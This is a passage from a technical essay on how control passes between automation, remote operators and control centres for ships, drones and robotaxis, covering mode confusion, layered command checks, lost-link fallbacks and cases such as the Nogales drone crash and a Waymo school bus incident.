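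There seem to be no published counts of which step fails most often in any kind of handover, so the weak points below are judgements based on a few trials and one accident. When automation hands over to an operator, the weak point is probably conveying the situation to the operator. Christensen and colleagues tested this with five people on milliAmpere1, a five-metre ferry prototype in Trondheim. Three had never driven a boat, and none had driven one remotely. They were asked to imagine being the captain of ten ferries. When one ferry met something unusual, a diver's flag on a buoy, staff took them to a control station, where the ferry was already carrying out a cautious manoeuvre.

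All five participants took over safely and brought the ferry to a dock. But they were often unsure when the system had first detected the problem and what had happened since, although the screens showed both. Those who watched the camera view missed details on the map, and those who relied on the map paid less attention to the scene. The participants found the software's written explanation too long to read when they had to act, and asked to see the ferry's course in the camera image. They knew that something was about to happen and were led to the right station, so the trial did not test whether they would have noticed the alert.

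The sequence can also be too slow. Neurohr and colleagues expect the operator and the automation to coordinate before the operator takes direct control, whereas the 2024 draft of the IMO code, as Christensen and colleagues quote it, requires navigation automation to "allow for control to be taken immediately". On milliAmpere1, moving the joystick is enough. Request, acceptance and transfer become a single movement, and the software blends the two sets of commands to avoid a jolt:

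τ_d = (1 − α) τ_m + (0.5 + 0.5α) τ_h

Here τ_m is the force the automation commands, τ_h is the force the human commands, and τ_d is the result. The factor α rises from 0 to 1 over a set transition time as the operator uses the joystick, and at α = 1 only the human's command has any effect.

Christensen and colleagues describe this as guaranteeing at least 50% human authority, which is slightly misleading. At the start the human's command has a weight of 0.5, but the automation's has a weight of 1. If the operator pushes to the left exactly as hard as the automation pushes to the right, the result still points right until

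1 − α = 0.5 + 0.5α, so α = 1/3

For the first third of the transition, the automation's commands prevail over the operator's. The blend matches the controls by briefly suspending the single-controller rule. This hardly matters on a small ferry moving at one knot, but if a ship were about to hit something, its operator would want the automation to give up control at once.

### Operator back to automation

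Release is the handover step most likely to fail, because a busy operator can turn away before the automation has control. Two simulated ships ran aground for this reason in Arholm's study.

The joystick on milliAmpere1 reduces this danger. If the operator leaves it alone for longer than the transition time, control gradually returns to the automation. But an operator may let go on purpose, for instance to let the ferry drift clear of a swimmer, and the automation then resumes control without anyone having decided that it should. On a large ship, it would be better for the operator to hand control back deliberately, and for an alarm to sound if the operator stops steering without doing so.

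Automation should also refuse control unless it can handle the current conditions and give enough warning of the next problem. At Nogales, the crew in effect handed the aircraft to its automation, which began to fly the lost-link route without engine power.

The pilots also had a poor idea of what the automation would do. The accident pilot was relying on a lost-link procedure that called for a climb to 15,000 feet, but the pilot who set up the mission had entered an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet. The aircraft could not have climbed to 15,000 feet without an engine, but even if the engine had been working, the crew would have expected the aircraft at the wrong altitude.

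The operator may have information that the automation lacks. If an operator steers around a fishing net and then hands control back to the automation, the ship may return to its planned course and cross the net. The operator first has to use a tactical command to mark the net on the ship's chart. This handback would be unsafe in a mode that allows steering but no changes to the plan.

### Front-line operator to situation room

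The request for help is the weak point in handing a case to a situation room because it tends to come late, as it did in MUNIN's trial. The Nogales pilot telephoned for help, but the instructor, who should have been in the room, was in another building. The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) recommends keeping a backup pilot, or someone who provides equivalent safety, readily available.

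This handover often involves the automation as well as the operator and the captain. If the operator has only been monitoring, the automation is steering, so the captain takes control from it while the operator explains the situation. Until the ship confirms that it is accepting commands from the situation room, the captain isn't steering and somebody still has to watch the automation, though the operator may feel that the job is over once the captain has heard the explanation.

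The desk should then become read-only for that ship, so that an operator who tries to help can't send a competing command. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* lists role ambiguity and fragmented interfaces among the difficulties it found. Either could leave two people unsure which of them should act.

### One centre to another

There is very little evidence on transfers between centres. The closest case is again Nogales, where a second, mobile ground station had been running for the whole flight. The instructor tried to regain contact from both stations and failed because the aircraft was already below the line of sight. This was a rescue attempt rather than a planned transfer, but it suggests that identifying the receiver is the weak point, since a centre can be switched on, with staff willing to take over, and still have no working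 link to the vehicle. The sending centre should keep control until the ship has answered a test message from the receiving centre.

Confirming a handover is harder between two control centres than between two desks. Suppose centre A offers a ship to centre B, B accepts, and the ship switches to B, but the ship's message to A gets lost. A's operators still think they have control. B could tell A directly, but that message might get lost too, and B would need a reply to know that it had arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem. No fixed number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree.

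The ship's own record stops both centres from steering at once, but centre A could still wrongly assume that the transfer has worked and stop watching. A should therefore keep watching until the ship confirms the transfer. At worst, both centres watch the same ship for a while, which wastes some attention but is much safer than neither watching.

### Mode confusion and the displays meant to prevent it

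Mode confusion happens when a person is wrong about which mode is active. An operator may think the automation is steering when it is waiting for commands, or may push a joystick that is not controlling the ship. The Nogales pilot made a closely related error when he thought his console was inactive but it was controlling the aircraft.

Christensen and colleagues recommend always showing the mode and who has authority, with a banner at every change. They also want critical information in the camera view, where the operator is already looking. After Nogales, the NTSB recommended alerts that adequately indicate safety-critical faults and appear in order of urgency. A more basic remedy is to avoid giving one lever two functions, at least when one of them cuts off the fuel.

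A mode label can mislead people. If it changes as soon as the operator presses "take control", it shows a request that the ship may not have accepted. It should read "requested" until the ship confirms. A frozen screen also keeps showing the last mode it received, and the system at Nogales displayed no message when a console froze. Showing the age of the data beside the label would help.

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) has built a workstation called Prometheus around these concerns. Gusev, Tufte and colleagues presented it in 2025. According to Christensen and colleagues, who used it in their own trial, the design emphasises the camera view, explicit cues for mode and authority, and predictable human control. The Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes how seven design cycles took it from a single screen in a van to a cockpit with a 225-degree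 display, directional sound and controls that give physical feedback.

The team evaluated the workstation using operators' comments, structured usability tests and biometric measurements, and tried it out on milliAmpere1. Ocean Autonomy Cluster reports that the displays, sound, feedback and control logic together "substantially improved" operators' awareness of the situation and reduced their mental load. It gives no figures and does not separate the effect of the mode cues from that of the other features.

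The later trial, with five people, is more specific about the cues but measured even less. Christensen and colleagues relied on interviews and participants' spoken thoughts, without rating scales or scores. One of their main observations was that cues for mode and authority needed to be persistent and explicit under time pressure. The workstation was already designed with such cues, which suggests that they were still too easy to miss.

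Neither evaluation shows whether the cues prevent mode confusion. A simulator study could test this fairly cheaply by blanking the screens at random moments and asking the operator who is steering each ship. Only half the operators would have the permanent mode label, and the experimenters would compare the number of wrong answers in each group.

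## How limits are enforced by procedure, interface and software

An operator who knows which mode is active can still send a command that the mode forbids, by mistake or on purpose. An organisation can guard against this with six layers: written procedures, logins, the design of the controls, checks in the control centre's software, checks on board the vehicle, and logs that somebody reviews afterwards.

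The uncrewed cargo ship in the narrow channel can be used to test each layer. Suppose its operator has tactical control, which allows the operator to change the ship's plan but not turn its rudder.

### Written procedures and certification

A procedure sets out who may use each mode and when. In the channel, it would require the operator to call the captain if the ship needs steering. Certification provides some evidence that the operator knows the procedure and can follow it.

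Procedural limits cost little, are quick to change and can be used even on a vehicle with no technical limits. They stop people who know the rules and have time to follow them. An operator in a hurry can easily skip a procedure, as the pilot near Nogales did with the checklist. Operators may also have the wrong kind of experience, as that pilot did, with most of his or her hours on a different model of drone. An intruder can ignore the procedure.

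STANAG 4586 is NATO's standard for making one country's control stations work with another country's drones. Edition 3 does not cover operators' proficiency and calls for separate guidelines on the minimum proficiency for each level of control. A control station can therefore comply with the standard even if its operator is untrained.

### Roles and logins

Software can enforce some of the rules when operators log in. Authentication establishes who is at the desk, and authorisation determines what that person may do. Kongsberg's *Remote Operation Centre* lists the two as separate modules and names three operator roles: navigator, engineer and supervisor. With these roles, the software could let an engineer control the engine but not the rudder.

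Assigning roles does little to limit operators if they can choose their own mode. *Cooperative interface of a swarm of UAVs* (2008), a paper on controlling groups of drones, treats the authority to select an operating mode as a second level of authority, on top of what each mode permits. If the cargo ship's operator can switch from tactical to direct control, they can bypass the ban on steering by pressing one more button. Changing modes therefore needs a separate permission, which the captain might hold.

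A login can give people permissions they shouldn't have if an administrator assigns the wrong role or forgets to withdraw an old one, if busy staff leave a desk logged in for the next shift, or if an intruder steals a password. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (Arnaoot, 2025) proposes an untested control system for autonomous ships that requires multi-factor authentication, for example a password together with a physical key. A stolen password would then be useless by itself, but an intruder could still use a desk where somebody has already logged in.

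A stricter login takes longer, and time spent logging in during a takeover counts towards the maximum response time, T_MR. It would be better for the captain to log in to the situation room at the start of the shift, though the room would then need a lock.

### Controls that the interface shows or hides

Leaving the rudder control off the screen is the simplest way to keep an operator from turning the rudder by accident. *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023), which presents an interface for rescue and inspection robots, shows both the value and the limits of this approach.

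The interface has three control levels. In supervisory control, the robot carries out a mission by itself while the operator watches. The operator can pause or stop the mission, skip a task or return to the previous one. In high-level control, the operator orders single actions, such as moving to a waypoint, and the robot plans how to carry them out. In direct control, the operator drives the robot or moves its arm with a gamepad. Supervisory control is close to monitoring with a few commands added, and the other two levels are close to tactical and direct control, respectively.

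An operator in supervisory control has to halt the mission before changing it or making the robot do anything its current behaviour does not support. The robot therefore never receives manual orders while pursuing its old task, and the operator has to take control deliberately. This procedure suits a robot that can stand still, but a ship in a cross-current or a fixed-wing drone can't simply halt, so it would need a safe interim behaviour, such as slowing down within the channel or circling.

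Fabian and von Stryk create the ordinary user's view from the developer's view by hiding its advanced settings. Users are then unlikely to change these settings by accident, but the functions behind them still exist, and anyone who can open the developer's view can use them.

The team also learned that an operator can cause a collision with commands that a permission check would allow in the current mode. On several occasions, operators thought the gamepad was controlling the robot's arm when it was in driving mode, and the robot bumped into its surroundings. The screen already showed the gamepad's mode, but the team added a separate operating mode for the arm, and the whole interface now changes colour when the operator enters it. Fabian and von Stryk don't report how many such errors occurred before or after the change.

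An on-screen button also works only if everything between the screen and the robot works. The interface's designers recommend its emergency stop only for non-critical situations because the signal travels over a standard network and might not arrive. The hardware stop buttons report their state to the software but work independently of it.

Limits are harder to build into interfaces that accept spoken or typed instructions. *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (Abdullah, Blow and colleagues, 2024) reports that such interfaces still lack a settled way of interpreting instructions, handling errors and allocating authority safely. A designer can remove a rudder button but can't stop an operator from saying "go left a bit", so the software would have to translate the sentence into a defined command and then check whether the current mode allows it.

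### Checks in the control centre's software

STANAG 4586 shows how such a check can work. This NATO standard defines five levels of interoperability, which describe what a control station may do with a drone.

| Level | What the station may do | Control of the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | receive or pass on sensor data indirectly | none |
| 2 | receive sensor data directly from the drone | none |
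| 3 | control and monitor the payload, such as a camera | none |
| 4 | control and monitor the aircraft | all except launch and recovery |
| 5 | control and monitor launch and recovery | launch and recovery |

A station can also hold levels 3 to 5 for monitoring only or for control only. In an older presentation, *Interoperability Levels*, each level from 3 upwards includes the one below it. Edition 3 makes the levels independent, so a station that flies the aircraft also needs level 3 to control the camera. This avoids ranking the levels, which would be misleading because NATO's definition of a payload includes weapons. A station with level 3 might therefore be able to release a weapon from an aircraft that it isn't allowed to steer.

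To get control, a station sends a request that names the level, the aircraft or payload, and whether it wants to monitor or control. A software module, which translates between NATO's standard messages and the aircraft's own, replies with what it has granted. If another station is already in control, the module refuses unless the new station asserts an override and the current one does not. The station flying the aircraft can also take over a payload from its operator simply by requesting it.

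Once connected, the station must send only messages that belong to its authorised level, so a camera operator with level 3 can't send a steering command by mistake. But level 4 includes both route changes and direct steering, so the levels alone can't enforce the rule on the cargo ship, where the operator may change the route but not steer directly. A centre would need a more detailed list of permitted commands for each mode.

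The filter has other gaps. The request identifies the control station but has no field for the person using it, so anyone at the station has its authority. A supervisor under pressure might give every station level 4 to avoid repeated requests. NATO also allows time-critical manual controls to connect directly to the module, bypassing the standard interface. An intruder who replaces the station's software also removes the filter. The module must still grant control before it accepts flight commands, but NATO allows the module to be on the ground, where the same intruder might reach it.

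### Checks on board the vehicle

An onboard check can still work when an intruder has taken over the whole control centre. In some situations, it is also the only check that is fast enough. In Arnaoot's example, a boat travelling at 10 metres per second detects another 100 metres ahead, approaching at the same speed. They would collide in 5 seconds. Arnaoot halves this for safety, and the sensors, steering, engine and emergency stop use 2.4 of the remaining 2.5 seconds. The 0.1 seconds left is too short for anyone ashore to help.

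The check can be quite short:

```
check(command, sender, mode, state, age):

    reason = none

    if sender is unverified or does not control this function:
        reason = "wrong sender"
    else if mode does not allow command:
        reason = "not allowed in this mode"
    else if age > age limit for this command:
        reason = "too old"
    else if command would be unsafe in this state:
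        reason = "unsafe"

    if reason = none:
        execute command
    else if vehicle can safely continue without command:
        refuse command and report reason
    else:
        enter fallback state and report reason
```

A forged message can't trigger the fallback by itself. If the ship can safely continue, it refuses the message and carries on.

The table shows three commands to the cargo ship. The age limits are invented, with 10 seconds for a change of plan and 1 second for a rudder command.

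| Command | Sender and mode | Age on arrival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the speed to 4 knots | operator, tactical control | 0.4 seconds | execute |
| Turn the rudder 10 degrees to port | operator, tactical control | 0.4 seconds | refuse, "not allowed in this mode" |
| Turn the rudder 10 degrees to port | captain, direct control | 6 seconds | enter fallback state, "too old" |

After the second command, the ship continues with its plan at 4 knots. By the third, the captain has taken direct control and wants to start turning at a bend. The command was valid when the captain sent it, but it waited in a queue while other messages went through. The ship has since travelled 12 metres, and the captain may have decided on a different rudder angle. The ship can't safely continue straight ahead either, because it would hit the bank, so the automation takes over and stops it in the channel.

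The ship calculates a message's age by comparing its time stamp with the ship's own clock, so that clock has to agree with the sender's. If the ship's clock is two seconds slow, a three-second-old command appears to be only one second old. NATO requires time stamps precise to a thousandth of a second and includes synchronising the clocks among the pre-flight tasks. Edition 3 allows a steering command one second to get from the operator's controls to the station's output, but sets no limit on the delay between the station and the module, so the age at which a message is too old has to be set at the receiving end.

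STANAG 4586 also provides for partial compliance, which the pseudocode leaves out. When a drone receives a steering command, it must begin the manoeuvre immediately but avoid unsafe flight states along the way. Carrying out a command as far as is safe is often more useful than refusing it, but the operator needs to know when the aircraft is doing less than they asked.

Operators also need to know why a command was refused, particularly when they are busy, because otherwise they may keep resending one that can never succeed. NATO handles this well for tasks with conditions, such as one that the drone must do after waypoint 3 but before waypoint 9. Each condition has its own number, so the operator can see which one the drone can't meet.

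An on-board check relies on the vehicle's data about its own situation, which is its most obvious weakness. If the designers forgot a hazard or the sensors missed one, the check may approve a course through a fishing net. An intruder can also falsify the vehicle's position. Arnaoot describes how researchers from Texas diverted an $80 million yacht by about 100 metres. He proposes comparing the satellite position with one from inertial sensors, which track the ship's own movements, and using whichever better fits its last position, speed and heading. But inertial sensors drift by 0.1 to 1 nautical mile an hour, so a false position that shifted slowly enough could look like ordinary drift.

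An intruder might instead alter the software that does the checking. Arnaoot guards against this with a second, simpler controller that monitors the main one. If the main controller stops sending data at the required rate or gives dangerous orders, the backup cuts the main controller's power, takes over and steers for the nearest safe point. Engineers can update the backup only through a physical port on the ship, which is a sensible precaution against remote attacks. However, somebody then has to visit every ship to correct a mistake in the backup, and a backup that wrongly classifies an order as dangerous could itself cause an accident.

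### Logs and review

A log may deter deliberate misuse, and people can use it to check how well the other layers work, but it doesn't stop the cargo ship's operator from doing anything. It should record each command with its sender, mode, age and result, including commands that the ship refused. If operators try several times a week to turn the rudder in a mode that doesn't allow it, either their training is poor or the mode is too restrictive.

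Abdullah and colleagues compared 12 control interfaces for underwater and other robots. Ten can record video, but only six can replay a mission, and none of the four open-source interfaces can. The comparison is incomplete because manufacturers don't disclose every feature. Video is a poor substitute for a command log because it may show a ship turning without showing whether the operator or the automation turned it.

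Logs help only if somebody acts on them. At Nogales, a log had recorded repeated console freezes before the crash. Entries are more likely to be ignored in a large centre because there are so many. If each of 100 ships refuses five commands a day, somebody has to review 500 refusals, most of which will be harmless. An intruder or a worried employee may also delete entries, so it makes sense to keep one copy on board and another ashore, under the control of different people.

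### Hard limits and emergency override

Suppose the fishing boat's skipper falls overboard in front of the cargo ship. The captain can't be reached, and the operator sees that the ship must turn but has no permission to turn it. A hard limit would block the command that might save the skipper. Designers can't foresee every such case, which is the main argument for a permanent override. Arnaoot insists on one for emergencies. Firlej and Taeihagh want standards to specify the manual override function and good practice for using it, since they expect human control to work together with a system's default controls. Some laws also require an override.

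The argument for hard limits is that people often misjudge emergencies. An operator who has never steered the ship might turn it into the net, or fail to notice that the automation is already avoiding the skipper. Operators may also get used to overriding a limit whenever it is inconvenient, and intruders could exploit the override. Arnaoot's design seems inconsistent on this point. The backup controller is supposed to protect the ship even if hackers breach every other defence, but remote operators can disengage "any onboard control", so a hacker with an operator's access could presumably disengage the backup.

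Designers can resolve part of the conflict by separating an override of the current controller from an override of the safety limits. Under STANAG 4586, one station can override another and take control of the aircraft, but the aircraft must still avoid unsafe flight states. The cargo ship could likewise let the operator take the helm in an emergency while still blocking a turn towards the bank. Operators can also have a permanent right to stop a vehicle without a right to steer it, although stopping isn't always safe.

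Speed caps, such as the one Tesla sets for its remote drivers, are another compromise. At 10 km/h, a car travels less than 3 metres during a one-second delay, compared with 14 metres at 50 km/h, and has a twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy. The cap reduces the harm from almost any mistake or intrusion, but it could be dangerous if the car has to get off a railway crossing quickly.

With two-person approval, the operator requests direct control and the captain confirms it from a separate login, so one mistaken person or one stolen password is not enough to gain control. However, the captain may approve by reflex, and approval takes time. If an operator needs 40 seconds to be ready and the captain needs another 30 to approve, T_MR rises to 70 seconds. An otherwise safe ship with a response deadline, T_DL, of one minute would then be unsafe. The captain could avoid this delay by approving in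 advance, for instance as the ship enters the channel.

Approval to use direct control should expire so that nobody can use a forgotten permission the next day. A captain might grant it for the 20 minutes that the ship's passage takes. The permission could run out in the middle of a turn, so the ship should warn the operator beforehand and let them keep steering after the time is up until the automation or another person has accepted control.

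A centre can also let operators override a limit at any time, but every override sets off an alarm throughout the room and is reviewed. This keeps the emergency command available and makes misuse easy to notice. It works only if operators trust the review to be fair, because fear of a penalty might make them hesitate.

The choice between a hard limit and an override that triggers an alarm should depend on how urgently someone might need the command. Taking the helm can be urgent, so an override with an alarm is probably safer. Reducing the minimum passing distance for a whole fleet is hardly ever urgent, so a hard limit with two-person approval has little downside. This would make the limits on strategic control stricter than those on direct control, although steering seems more dangerous.

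### What each mode should do when communication is lost

When a ship loses contact, operators ashore cannot respond, so their T_MR is effectively infinite until the link returns. The ship can continue only until T_DL expires, then must begin its fallback. How much changes immediately depends on the control mode.

| Mode | What the vehicle loses | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | someone who might notice a problem and call for help | continue its plan until T_DL expires, and avoid areas where it is likely to need help |
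| Strategic control | new goals and routes | follow the last instruction within the same limits, unless the instruction has expired |
| Tactical control | corrections and approvals | complete an approved manoeuvre if it is still safe, but start none that needs approval |
| Direct control | steering and speed commands | return control to the automation if it can handle the conditions, and otherwise enter the fallback state at once |

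Direct control is the most difficult case. An operator often takes the helm because the automation can't handle the situation, such as in a lock, so the automation may be unable to take it back. Keeping the last rudder angle and thrust would be worse, since the ship would keep turning with nobody in control. The fallback has to be ready before the operator takes over, and direct control should be unavailable where the ship has no safe fallback, unless the alternative is more dangerous.

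The ship also has to detect that the link is lost. Control centres and vehicles can exchange regular "heartbeat" messages to do this, and STANAG 4586 includes one. A second or two of silence may be too long in direct control, while a ship in mid-ocean under strategic control could wait several minutes before reacting. If the time limit is too short, every brief interruption causes an unnecessary stop.

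Sometimes the link fails in only one direction, so the operator's commands may still reach the ship within half a second while the video on the operator's screen is five seconds old. The check above would accept these commands because it measures only how long each one took to arrive. A better design would attach to each command the time of the latest picture the operator had received, so the ship could also refuse commands based on an old view. Hector UI displays the delay and frame rate on each camera image but leaves the operator to decide whether the picture is recent enough.

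NATO lets the lost-link strategy vary by type of aircraft, and its list of tasks includes preparing the strategy before the flight and monitoring it during the flight. Operators also need to know the strategy. The Nogales pilot was wrong about the altitude his drone would fly at if it lost its link.

When the link returns, the vehicle should discard any queued commands and report its current state before it accepts new ones. It shouldn't restore direct control automatically, because the operator may have left the desk or still be holding the controls in their old positions. The operator should request control again, as in any other handover.

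An intruder who can't send valid commands may still be able to jam the link and force the vehicle into its fallback. If a drone always flies home by the same route or a ship always stops where it is, the intruder knows where to find it. A vehicle that has several safe fallbacks for different situations is harder to exploit, but also harder for its operators to predict.

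## What robotaxi companies let remote staff do

Robotaxi companies apply limits like these on public roads every day. In early 2026, several described their limits in letters to US Senator Edward Markey, who had sent seven companies 14 questions about remote staff. The replies came from Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which develop or operate automated cars. The letters give the fullest public account of what remote staff may do, but the companies were describing their own practices to a senator who was already critical.

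All seven companies say that automation drives and people help when the system requests it. This is mostly tactical control, which is called remote assistance for road vehicles. Only Tesla lets its remote staff take over the driving.

| Company | Answering questions or approving plans | Proposing a path | Moving the vehicle directly | Speed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | information and advice | not specified | no | none needed |
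| May Mobility | yes | yes | no | none needed |
| Motional | yes | yes | no | none needed |
| Nuro | "limited, structured input" | not specified | no | none needed |
| Tesla | yes | yes | short nudges, and direct control as a last resort | 10 mph in direct control |
| Waymo | yes | yes | one tool, unused outside training | 2 mph |
| Zoox | yes | yes | no | none needed |

The authority of remote assistance staff varies considerably between companies. An Aurora specialist advises a truck much as a dispatcher advises a driver. A Motional agent may suggest two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pickup area. May Mobility staff may approve choices that take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, which can loosen a limit on the automation. The onboard software must still validate each choice and may reject, adjust or delay it.

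The companies also differ on monitoring. Zoox's remote team monitors the fleet but doesn't get involved with a car until the automation requests help. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests and can't connect to a car at will. Waymo's assistants don't watch cars between requests.

### Waymo's pool of assistants

When Waymo's onboard software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of remote agents, and the system picks an available one with the right certification. The agent might check whether the car is clean, answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. The automation stays in control while it waits, and it resolves most requests before an agent answers, according to Waymo's letter. The software can use or reject any answer that arrives. The exchange typically takes seconds, and the agent then returns to the pool.

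Waymo's software enforces certification by limiting each agent's account to the tools for which the agent has passed a test. Agents can't access the systems that enforce this limit. They therefore can't get a more powerful tool by switching modes, which was the weakness of roles that let operators choose their own mode.

The most senior agents form the Event Response Team, which works entirely from the United States. They respond to collisions, deal with police and passengers, and arrange towing. They may also move the car after a collision. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, after the student had walked to the side of the road. The same instruction could be dangerous if somebody were still lying near the car, so it makes sense to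 reserve this job for people with extra training.

The team also has a tool for a car that has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo writes that nobody has used the tool outside training. It also writes that no human can start driving one of its cars remotely, which is hard to reconcile with having the tool. Waymo doesn't explain in the letter who selects the steering angle or whether the automation can reject the prompt. Depending on the answers, the tool is either a very restricted form of direct control or an unusually detailed tactical command.

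About 70 assistants are on duty at any time, a figure that includes the Event Response Team, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control*. Roughly half of Waymo's assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo gave its fleet as over 3,000 vehicles, so the average is

3,000 / 70 ≈ 43 vehicles per assistant

This figure is already out of date. In June 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported a recall of nearly 4,000 Waymo cars. If the number of assistants had not changed, the average would have risen to about 57 cars per assistant.

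Neither average measures workload, because an assistant has no set of 43 cars to look after. MUNIN's operator with six ships had to watch all six, whereas a Waymo assistant works more like someone in a call centre. The workload depends on how many requests need an answer and how long each one takes:

busy assistants = requests per hour × average handling time in hours

Waymo reports more than 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 2,400 an hour. If each trip led to one 15-second request, an average of 10 of the 70 assistants would be busy. If each trip led to three one-minute requests, Waymo would need 120 assistants, and with only 70 the queue would keep growing. The ratio of 43 vehicles per assistant is the same in both cases. Waymo did not give the number of requests or their average length, so we can't tell where between these extremes it operates.

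An average also doesn't show what happens on bad days. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* describes a large power outage in San Francisco that left many Waymo cars standing in busy streets. An outage like this could overload the assistants, though SlashGear does not report that this one did. If 500 cars need help at the same moment and each takes two minutes, 70 assistants handling one car each would reach the last cars after 14 minutes.

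Zoox describes a more useful measure, tracking in real time how busy its remote staff are at each centre. It can respond by bringing in more people, moving sessions to another centre or making fewer robotaxis available.

### Tesla's last resort

Tesla gives its remote operators a longer list of commands. According to Tesla's letter, they may advise the car, change its path or destination, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, lock or unlock the doors, and reboot its systems. They may drive the car only when every other action has failed. Tesla says the purpose is to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

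An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then enforces a maximum of 10 mph (about 16 km/h). The system also limits acceleration, and it checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting commands. Operators log in with a hardware-based second factor, and internal software assigns them to cars.

The letter is slightly inconsistent about when an operator may take over. One passage allows it at up to 2 mph, and another requires the car to be stationary. More importantly, the safety checks Tesla lists as examples do not include one that would stop the car from driving into an obstacle. The list may be incomplete, but Tesla's crash reports suggest that such a check is either missing or not very effective.

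### How far a car travels during the delay

Ten miles per hour is 4.47 metres per second, so during a delay of 250 milliseconds a remotely driven car covers

4.47 × 0.25 ≈ 1.1 metres

This calculation combines Tesla's speed limit with Waymo's delay. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds between a car and its staff abroad, who don't drive the cars. Tesla has published no figure for its own operators, so its real delay could be longer or shorter.

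It also leaves out most of the steps between a hazard appearing and the car responding. The picture has to reach the operator, the operator has to react, and the command has to travel back. The table's one-second reaction time is invented, and its figure for the delay to and from the Philippines assumes that the signal takes equally long each way.

| Delay | Total time | Distance at 10 mph |
|---|---|---|
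| Waymo, US staff, one way | 150 ms | 0.7 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad, one way | 250 ms | 1.1 m |
| Motional, both directions | 380 ms | 1.7 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad, both directions | 500 ms | 2.2 m |
| The same, with one second for the operator to react | 1,500 ms | 6.7 m |

The car has still not begun to brake at the end of each of these distances. The Waymo figures are medians, so half of all messages take longer. Zoox reported a worst-case delay of 333 milliseconds and May Mobility reported 500, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office that followed the letters. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance.

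Markey's staff see the longer delay to the Philippines as a safety risk and argue that it undermines Waymo's claim that physical distance matters much less than the network. Waymo replies that its two US sites are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. The route to the Philippines evidently adds some delay, but an extra 100 milliseconds hardly matters for advice, because an answer takes seconds in total. If it takes five seconds, the extra delay adds 2%.

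The delay matters more, because the scene can change while an agent is looking at it. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, much like the age limit in the onboard check described earlier. Zoox relies on the car to ignore advice that no longer matches what its sensors detect.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Waymo's arrangement failed in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms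 were still out, though there was no crash.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent gave that answer. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus by then, which may have made the scene look normal. It seems unlikely that the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture, two possibilities Markey raises in his report. Waymo's staff without US licences are overseas, and this agent was in Michigan. An ordinary delay would not have changed what the agent saw, because the car was standing still and the bus kept its stop arms out throughout.

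The car had stopped, so its response deadline, T_DL, was long, and looking at the bus for another ten seconds would have done very little harm. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional also measures how quickly its staff resolve a request. Speed is a poor target when a car is waiting for children, though it is reasonable when a car is blocking a junction.

The onboard software could have rejected the answer but did not. In Waymo's own example of its software overruling an agent, a cyclist was about to enter the path the agent had suggested. The car's sensors can detect a cyclist whatever the agent believes. But the software sends a human the question of whether a bus is displaying its stop signals because the human's answer may be better than its own, so there is less reason for it to reject that answer.

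One safer design would have the software act on a single yes but require a second agent to confirm a no. A wrong yes makes the car wait longer than it needs to, but a wrong no may cause it to drive past children who are crossing the road.

Remote staff are probably only part of the problem with school buses. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update meant to fix it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has since opened a query into whether the update worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports 19 violations documented by the Austin school district and six by schools in Atlanta, and does not mention remote staff in any of them. Waymo says it has made significant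 improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

Philip Koopman, a researcher on automated vehicle safety, had already pointed out that the recall did not fully solve the problem. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. He wrote before the NTSB published the agent's answer, so his criticism concerns the automation and the recall.

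### Crashes under remote driving

Tesla has reported to NHTSA five crashes that happened while a remote operator was controlling the car. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) quotes or describes Tesla's reports on the first three, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* summarises Electrek's later account of the other two.

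| Date and place | Why the car needed help | What it hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | would not move forward | kerb and metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | needed help with navigation | construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | stopped on a dead-end road | hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | stopped between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV | the SUV | 0.4 mph |
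| August 2026, Austin | not stated; in an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster | the dumpster | 1 mph |

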